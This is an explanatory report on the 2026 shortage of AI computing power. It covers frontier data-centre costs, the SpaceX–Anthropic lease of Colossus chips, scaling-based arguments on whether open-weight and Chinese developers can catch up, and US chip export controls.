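A forum post, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, estimates the cost of building a data centre for training frontier models. In 2024 such a site held 100,000 H100s and cost $5–7 billion. The 2025 equivalent, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, cost $7–11 billion. For 2026 the post takes as the minimum OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 chips and one gigawatt of power, at a cost of $35–45 billion. These are an outsider's rough calculations, made before this year's rise in component prices.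 If they are about right, the cost of a frontier site rose roughly sixfold in two years.

Few companies can pay that. According to Hindustan Times, Google's parent, Alphabet, expects to invest up to $200 billion in 2026, enough for four or five such campuses if it bought nothing else. OpenAI's expected compute spending of about $50 billion this year would cover just one. The Canadian developer Cohere was worth $6.8 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the cost of one campus. The forum post named only five companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build human-level AI, the same five as in Epoch AI's estimates. Its author knew of no others that would have enough compute in 2026.

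Developers can rent compute instead of building a campus. Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, which spreads the cost over years and lets it pay from current sales. But long leases bring back much of the fixed cost. Anthropic has committed about $115 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft over periods ending between 2033 and 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. IBTimes UK also cites an earlier Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A developer with such contracts owes most of the money even if its customers leave. In the entry model, the contracts move part of *c*, the cost a firm pays only when it makes a sale, into *F*, the fixed cost.

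### Ways to leave the frontier

A developer that cannot afford its own frontier programme can close, merge with another company or lease its compute to a rival. It can also stop training models from scratch and build on another firm's model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use). These choices differ in how they affect the number of developers and the concentration of compute. The table applies them to SpaceXAI, using Epoch AI's medians for December 2025 and the effective number of developers described earlier. All the cases except the lease are hypothetical.

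| What SpaceXAI does | Developers training frontier models | Effective number by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 5 | 4.5 |
| Leases 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic | 5 | 4.2 |
| Merges with Anthropic | 4 | 3.8 |
| Closes, and its chips go to companies outside the five | 4 | 3.8 |
| Keeps its chips but builds on another firm's model | 4 | 4.5 |

Building on another firm's model is the easiest of these exits to miss, because the developer keeps its name, products and customers, and may still appear in counts of model releases. Its costs fall sharply because fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. If the underlying model is closed, however, the developer depends on a company that may also compete with it. Vipra and Korinek warned that such a provider could cut off access and make businesses built on its model unviable.

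Mergers can be hard to recognise too. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra call this an "acquisition-by-proxy" and describe similar deals between Amazon and Adept, and between Google and Character.ai. The smaller companies formally survived, but much of their expertise went to firms with far more compute.

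The present shortage cannot have caused the deals, which came two years earlier, but high compute costs might have. Korinek and Vipra argue that researchers prefer employers who can give them enough compute for advanced work. A laboratory short of chips may therefore lose its staff before it runs out of money, and its failure will look like a hiring problem. Weak sales or a better offer from Microsoft could also lead staff to leave, so the departures alone don't establish the cause.

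xAI itself merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026, in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports. The merger left the number of frontier developers unchanged, because SpaceX had no other frontier laboratory. xAI's heavy losses while it was building data centres would explain why it needed a richer parent. Musk ran both companies, though, and could have wanted to combine them anyway.

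### The SpaceX–Anthropic lease

In February 2026 Musk wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". In late March one of Anthropic's founders, Tom Brown, visited him at xAI's offices in California to negotiate for computing power. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. It immediately doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code, the coding tool that had caused its shortage of computing power. Musk said that Anthropic's senior staff had impressed him.

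SpaceX had less use for Colossus 1 than its size suggests. The site contains several generations of Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes this mixture as ill-suited to training xAI's Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. SpaceX moved training to the newer Colossus 2, where it was working on Grok 5. In its share prospectus, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX called the lease a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" and said it expected to sign similar contracts.

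That prospectus, published on 20 May, gave the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Musk then said that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days because it might need the capacity back. After the first three months, either company could give 90 days' notice to end the lease. By June the lease covered about 325,000 chips across both data centres, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings. That works out to about $5.30 an hour per chip, compared with $2.35 for an H100 in March and the $3.70 that Krea paid for a Blackwell chip. Some of the leased chips are newer than the H100, but Anthropic was probably paying a large premium for capacity it could use immediately, as Epoch AI also suspected.

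The companies have since enlarged the deal several times. Reuters reported in September that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the maximum at $84.5 billion. The public version of 26 October raised it to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the leases could end between April and June. According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts, described in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Anthropic would not extend the arrangement beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company has announced a cancellation.

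In the December 2025 figures, moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic cuts SpaceXAI's compute by about half, to 315,000, and raises Anthropic's to 1.49 million. The effective number of developers falls from 4.5 to 4.2, although all five remain, because the smallest has shrunk and one of the leaders has grown.

This calculation exaggerates SpaceX's loss because the company was expanding quickly at the same time. Epoch AI says SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, and by mid-2026 SpaceXAI already had around 1.1 million available, excluding the roughly 280,000 it had leased out. That was 1.8 times its compute at the end of 2025, and it would have been 2.2 times with the leased chips. If the five leading developers kept up their 2025 pace, their combined compute roughly doubled in those six months, and the lease turned a small gain in SpaceXAI's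 share into a small loss.

The amount leased has probably grown since then. The monthly payment due from December is two and a half times the one agreed in May, which would cover about 800,000 chips at the same price per chip, or fewer if rents are higher or the chips are newer. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by year-end. SpaceXAI's share will depend on how many of them it keeps for itself.

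Leasing out chips can also help a developer keep building frontier models. SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's original rent of $1.25 billion a month comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, so part of it may be funding Grok. The lease is also easier to reverse than a merger. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that, if the lease ended, it could easily rent the chips to others because of the shortage, or use them for its own models. Anthropic would then have to replace a large part of its capacity within 90 days.

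### New laboratories and Nvidia's support

Investors have kept funding new laboratories during the shortage. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, launched Discovery Loop in August 2026 with several other well-known researchers. AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March. Two slightly older companies started by former OpenAI leaders have made agreements with Nvidia. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announced in March that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence agreed to a partnership in July that also involves Vera Rubin systems.

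None of these companies is close to the leaders in compute. Forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates a median of 0.21 gigawatts for Discovery Loop and 0.12 for Reflection AI, another new laboratory. By mid-October AMI Labs had not disclosed a dedicated compute contract with a stated size, and the money it raised in March would pay for about 3 percent of a one-gigawatt campus. If Thinking Machines received its full gigawatt, it would have a frontier-scale site by 2026 standards. But FutureSearch doubts that it can raise the money quickly, and the leaders will have grown by the time the gigawatt arrives.

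A new laboratory might make up for a lack of chips with a better method. In the comments on the forum post about frontier sites, a reader asked whether Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $2 billion, could compete. The reply was that a breakthrough might attract the money for a large data centre, but building one would take at least a year. In that time, rivals could learn of the idea or discover it themselves, and they already had the compute to use it. xAI shows that a newcomer can build fast enough to catch up, but it relied on Musk's ability to raise billions, and a site cost much less in 2024.

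Dean and Sutskever are also unusual founders because investors and suppliers know them by reputation, which may get them better terms than an unknown team. Radical Ventures, one of Discovery Loop's backers, contacts compute suppliers before deciding whether to invest in a company, so that capacity will be available. A shortage can close this route to most researchers except a few famous ones.

Nvidia's support gives a laboratory access to chips, but the laboratory still has to find the money for them. Nvidia benefits from having many buyers, and it gains another customer independent of the hyperscalers. Other newcomers rely on a hyperscaler from the start. Google's cloud business supplies Discovery Loop, and in June it agreed to provide a large Vera Rubin cluster to Ineffable Intelligence, another new laboratory. Both laboratories may compete with Google's own models.

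Nvidia's backing has not always kept a laboratory independent. Nvidia had invested in Inflection AI before Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. FutureSearch puts the chance of a similar outcome for Reflection AI at about 25 percent.

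## Whether open-weight and other compute-poor developers can keep up

Most developers work with a small fraction of the leaders' compute and try to stay a few months behind them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now usually called Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Z.ai still makes some of the world's strongest open-weight models. Whether it and others can keep doing this in a shortage depends on what they need compute for and how quickly better methods reduce that need.

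### What open-weight developers need compute for

The final training run of a leading open-weight model can be fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2.5 model with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak at the 16-bit precision common in training, the run would take 4 million chip-hours, or 2,000 H100s for twelve weeks. It would cost $6.8 million at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 per chip-hour and $9.5 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35. Moonshot's actual chips and prices may have been quite different. Still, a developer that can raise tens of millions of dollars could afford such an increase, if it found a supplier willing to rent 2,000 chips for only three months.

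But the final run is probably not the largest use of compute. Before it, a developer trains many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and most of these experiments produce nothing useful. Developers also run existing models to produce training material. A model might attempt a programming problem a hundred times, and the developer then trains the next model on the attempts that pass a test. This takes the same chips and memory as serving customers. A developer without the compute to do much of either kind of work has to guess more often, and a wrong guess can waste the final run.

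Hosting is the one large use of compute that an open-weight developer can leave to others. Once the developer publishes the parameters, any company with enough accelerators can run the model for users. This saves the developer a lot of compute, but the income from those users goes to the host.

### Why free release makes compute harder to finance

A closed developer pays for training by charging more for each answer than the answer costs to produce. Suppose a batch of output costs $1 in compute, and the developer must charge $1.50 to recover its training costs. If the model is open, a host that never paid for training can charge $1.10 and still make a profit, so customers will tend to choose the host. In the entry model described earlier, the host pays the unit cost *c* but not the fixed cost *F*. When a shortage raises *F*, the open-weight developer has no easy way to pass the increase on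 to users.

The money then has to come from investors or from another business. A developer can also sell access for a while before it publishes the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Eleven days is a short time to recover the cost of a model. A developer without steady sales is also unlikely to have the 30 percent deposit and guarantor that some cloud companies want.

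Arcee lost its funding and its chips when the deal mentioned earlier collapsed, because one partner was to supply both. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told the Journal that he now takes such offers "with a grain of salt until it's real". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, also complained about suppliers that announce large sites and then cancel them or build much less. Hindustan Times reports that some startups are desperate enough to sign with providers that have poor security or infrastructure. Theft of the finished weights matters little to a developer that plans to publish them anyway, but unreliable machines can interrupt a training run for days.

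Some hosting companies have started buying chips because they can no longer rent enough to serve their customers, according to The Information. A host that cannot raise the money to buy chips may have to turn users away. A model that is free to download can therefore still be expensive or slow to use.

The shortage also brings open models more users. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, as saying that use of open-weight models surged in the spring because the flagship models had become "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Most of the extra spending presumably goes to whoever hosts the models, so it helps the developers only if they also host them.

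### Who released open weights in 2026

Meta used to make the best-known open models, the Llama series. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that by February 2026, all the open models people were comparing with the frontier came from China. In April, Meta offered a new model, Muse Spark, only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without having its parameters. Meta had previously offered its strongest models openly, though one closed model does not mean that it has given up open release.

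Alibaba began keeping some of its larger models closed before the shortage. It published a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in July 2025, but sold the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only through an API that September, and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026. Google published the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in April 2026 but kept its much more capable Gemini models closed. Moonshot, by contrast, became less restrictive. Epoch AI lists restrictions on the use of its November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, but none on K2.5 or K2.6, released in January and April 2026. Z.ai also published GLM-5 without restrictions that February.

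Alibaba and Google have other businesses that can pay for open models, but they keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Moonshot and Z.ai have less income from other sources, yet they release their strongest models openly. They may see open release as the only way to win users from better-known rivals. If so, expensive compute could lead them to close their models once they have enough customers. These releases alone do not show whether the shortage has influenced any developer's release policy.

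### The catch-up argument

Suppose a leader needs 100 units of compute to reach some capability, and a follower has 10. Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction over time in the compute needed for a given capability. If it improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the same capability needs 100/*g*^*t* units. The follower can reach it when that number falls to 10, which takes

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

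years. With a threefold improvement each year, *t* is about 2.1. The follower catches up with the leader's old capability in just over two years without adding a chip.

But the leader can use the same improvements. After those 2.1 years, its 100 units of compute can do what 1,000 would have done at the start, while the follower's 10 can do what 100 would have done. The leader still has ten times as much effective compute, and is probably using it for something the follower cannot yet do.

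Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the follower's gain from greater efficiency the access effect and the leader's gain the performance effect. They imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches each new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the others reach it, the large investor has more advanced capabilities, so more developers gain any given capability but their order stays the same.

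Their measure of efficiency includes the price of compute as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. In a shortage, compute gets more expensive instead. The price performance of AI chips used to double about every two years, but the cost of renting an H100 has just risen by 60 percent in one year. The table shows how long a developer with a fixed dollar budget would have to wait for a given capability to become ten times cheaper.

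| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Gain per year | Wait if compute gets cheaper as before | Wait if its price is constant | Wait if its price rises 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 33 years |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.1 years |
| Language models | 2.8-fold | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 4.0 years |
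| Round figure used above | 3-fold | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

Nobody expects rents to rise 60 percent a year for decades, so the 33-year figure mainly shows how easily rising prices can cancel slow technical progress. The access effect is weakest during a shortage, when small developers most need it. Even with threefold progress, a lasting shortage would more than double the wait, from 1.6 years to 3.7.

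The estimates of efficiency vary widely and are getting old. Pilz and colleagues cite both figures for image recognition, which differ because they cover different periods and use different methods. The figure for language models comes from a 2024 paper, so it predates most models that reason at length before answering. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen much faster, by at least a factor of nine a year in data from 2025, but cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also contributed to that fall.

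Epoch AI's data on individual models suggest that efficiency was still improving in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of its R1 model with about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and December's V3.2 with 4.2 × 10²⁴. The score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 142.2 to 146.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and some of the gain may have come from better training data, so an annual rate calculated from these models would be unreliable.

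### Diminishing returns

A constant tenfold gap in compute might come to matter less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue this for what they call meek models, those trained on a small budget. They start from an empirical formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

Here *C* is the compute used in training. The 1.7 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ten times as much compute reduces only the first term, by 30 percent at any scale, so the improvement is small once that term is small.

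In their main example, the spending gap grows to much more than tenfold. A leader and a follower both start by spending $1,000. The follower never spends more, while the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. For both, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together make each dollar go 3.9 times as far each year. The table shows results from their formula, with the initial reducible loss set to 100.

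| Year | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the follower by year ten. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057 the peak comes after nine or ten years.

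A small gap in loss may still be a large gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues note that learning the rules of arithmetic helps a model predict only a tiny share of all text. They are also unsure whether their result applies to models trained by trial and error or on data from other models, since the formula assumes a fixed body of human text. Those methods have become central to frontier training. The evidence they collected was mixed. The gap to the best models had narrowed quickly among models that cost about the same to run, but it seemed constant or growing among models of similar size.

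### Which gaps close

A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, narrowed the claim by showing that convergence depends on how one measures capability. If a measure has a maximum, such as a test score out of 100, the follower eventually gets as close to that maximum as the leader does. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ operations raises log log *C*, in base 10, only from 1.38 to 1.68, and hardly anything useful grows that slowly.

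Two common ways of judging the same models can therefore give opposite answers. Suppose a task has many steps, and the leader makes a mistake on a step half as often as the follower. If a model's error rate per step is *ε*, the longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
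| Follower, early | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Leader, early | 0.5% | 95% | 138 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1,386 steps |

Customers who only need ten-step tasks will soon see no reason to pay for the leader's model, but for those who want to hand over the longest possible project, the leader's advantage will have grown from 69 steps to 693. This advantage is expensive, because halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under the usual scaling formula.

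Fogelson and colleagues compare the first customer to a chess player. Chess engines keep improving with more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a human opponent gains nothing more from the best engine. Better models would probably add little for Krikorian's routine tasks either. But when the best model takes the whole prize, as in a competition for a government contract, a leader can win every time by a tiny margin. Compute-poor developers may therefore keep a large market but lose the customers who pay the most, and whose payments finance the leaders' next models.

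Even on measures where the gap eventually closes, it first widens, as in the loss example. A small laboratory could run out of money before the gap closes.

### If compute stops growing

A severe shortage might stop compute from growing at all. In Pilz and colleagues' analysis, which starts by assuming constant budgets, the leaders keep their lead. Growth in the leaders' spending then widens that lead. If compute stopped growing for everyone, the lead would stop widening but would not shrink.

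Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in loss changes little if the leader's spending stops growing after five years. In the example above, the gap in year ten would be about 8 instead of 10, because by then further spending was barely reducing the leader's loss. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, stopping the growth in spending would matter more, because the gap would stay constant instead of growing every year.

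A halt in compute growth would still put the follower further behind in time. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and each year both developers' compute grows 2.6-fold and their efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 7.8-fold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's present level after about 13 months. If compute stops growing but efficiency continues to triple each year, the follower takes about 25 months to reach that level. The ratio between the two developers is unchanged because both slow down equally, but the follower's customers wait about twice as long for what the leader already sells.

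All these calculations also assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. Experiments need compute, so a halt could slow that improvement. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that constraints force companies to concentrate on their best ideas. His example is OpenAI's decision to end Sora, but that decision did not produce a better method.

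### Improvements that only show at large scale

Some improvements in algorithms help large models more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress was of this kind, raising the exponent in the loss formula. If a new method raises the exponent from 0.155 to 0.170, a developer with ten times another's compute has its effective advantage grow from 10-fold to about 12.5-fold, even though both use the method. Several such improvements would widen the gap considerably.

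Small laboratories would also struggle to discover these improvements. A method that makes no difference in a run on 100 chips may be valuable on 100,000, so a laboratory with 100 chips would sensibly discard it. It could adopt the method after someone else had shown that it works, but only if it heard about it. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, advances have spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff changing jobs. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which they can use before anyone else and at lower cost.

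Fogelson and colleagues argue that gaps on measures with an upper limit would still close eventually, as long as some progress is shared, but a small laboratory would not catch up soon if most advances stayed secret. Open-weight developers help each other by publishing their models' parameters, which reveal a model's design to anyone who downloads them. If expensive compute forced several of these developers to close their models, the rest would lose some of that help.

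### Chinese developers under export controls

American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had less compute to work with for years. Their situation is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on a compute shortage, because outside events imposed the shortage on them. If a lack of chips drove developers out or left them far behind, it should have happened first in China.

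The leading Chinese developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have continued to release new models. Z.ai published GLM-4.6 in September 2025, GLM-4.7 in December and GLM-5 in February 2026, and has since released further versions up to GLM-5.3. Some smaller Chinese laboratories may have stopped training models, but that would not show up in a list of the best models.

These developers save compute in several ways. Alibaba's Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each piece of text, so producing a word takes about a tenth of the arithmetic that a conventional model of that size would need. Open-weight developers also train small models on far more data than the usual formula recommends. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts recent ones at 20 times the recommended amount of data per parameter. Such a model takes more compute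 to train but less to run, which suits users who are short of chips. In January 2025 Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Leading developers can use all of these methods too.

### How far behind they are

Since 2023, American developers have made every model that set a new record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Most of the recent estimates of the lag for open-weight models are shorter.

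| What is compared | When published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on another general index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

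Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. It also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In its data, the best closed score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month estimate may be shorter partly because people usually measure the lag on the day a new open model appears, when it is closest to the leaders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows this limitation. It gives a lag of 3.4 months because GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

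The UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months is at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range. In May, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese developers, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

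How close Kimi K3 comes to the frontier depends on the test. Axios reports that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks when it appeared in July. But AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in tests that it was significantly worse than the newest frontier models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes one of these tests, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels.

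Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private test results and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may use hosts that run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. If the factor of two applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the real lag would be closer to eight months than four.

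An open model eight months behind the frontier is still useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that sharply increased Anthropic's revenue. Open models can now do dangerous work too. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for around $1,000 each. A compute shortage that left only a few developers at the frontier would not by itself limit such abilities to those developers.

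These estimates don't fully capture the effect of the 2026 shortage, because developers planned many of the models released in the spring, and probably reserved chips for them, before rents rose. Any effect on the lag should appear in models released from late 2026 onwards.

### Why the Chinese case may mislead

By the calculation above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 13 months behind. Chinese developers have usually been closer than that. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If general progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, it would have cut it by a factor of only 1.7 in those months.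 Moonshot must have reduced its compute further in some other way, or the estimates are wrong.

Chinese developers may have access to more chips than the export controls suggest. They could use smuggled chips, rent accelerators in data centres abroad, or buy Chinese-designed chips. The Information has reported Nvidia chip sales to China worth more than $7 billion, compared with the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The more compute Chinese developers obtained, the weaker their success is as evidence that developers can manage with little compute.

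They may also have learned from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer can then spend much less on experiments and on producing good training data, because the leader has already done that work. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak in cyber tasks. That would make sense if the leaders' public models refused to give detailed help with attacks, because Moonshot would then have had few good answers to copy.

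Distillation works only while there is a stronger model to copy and its owner cannot prevent the copying. A developer that relies on it will tend to stay behind the leaders, and could fall further behind if they restricted access or kept their best models for internal use. The leaders might well do so in a shortage, because serving customers uses compute they could otherwise spend on research.

The controls also create a different kind of scarcity from the one small laboratories elsewhere face. They restrict which chips can enter China, but they also keep American developers from competing for the chips made there. Arcee, by contrast, has to find chips in the same market as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have multi-year contracts and enough revenue to pay more. Even if it matched Moonshot's efficiency, it might be unable to rent the 2,000 chips for its next model.

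## How governments decide who is supplied

A government can change who gets scarce chips by restricting exports, giving domestic or defence buyers priority, directing chips to chosen firms, or buying capacity for public use. These measures don't increase the world's supply unless the government also pays for new factories, so securing chips for one developer leaves fewer for the others.

### Restricting exports

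The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese customers the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, and a rule allowing such sales took effect on 15 January 2026. The Commerce Department used to presume that it would refuse these licences but now judges each application separately, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Sellers must certify that the United States has enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The number of chips they ship to China also cannot exceed half the number they ship to customers in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

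Few of the chips reached China. By May the department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that official records list approvals for that many Nvidia and AMD chips up to May, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October. But around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

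An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about as much compute as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. That is a large loss for Chinese developers as a group, but it matters less for any one training run. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough to complete the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, estimated earlier at 4 million chip-hours, in 17 days. Export limits probably restrict experiments and the number of users a developer can serve more than they restrict individual training runs, which would fit with the survival of China's leading laboratories.

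Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November 2026 closes much of this route. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, by the TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Kimi K2.5 run would take 32 weeks on 750 chips. Because the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, a company could perhaps still rent several separate clusters just below it and use them for experiments, though not for one large run.

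The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. The department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also asked Congress for a new law on the matter, apparently because it thought it needed one.

Other customers will buy or rent the chips that Chinese companies cannot. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that it would cost nothing because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, export controls slightly ease the shortage for everyone else in Nvidia's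 queue. Small American laboratories are not in that queue, so they gain only if their cloud providers make some of the chips available to them.

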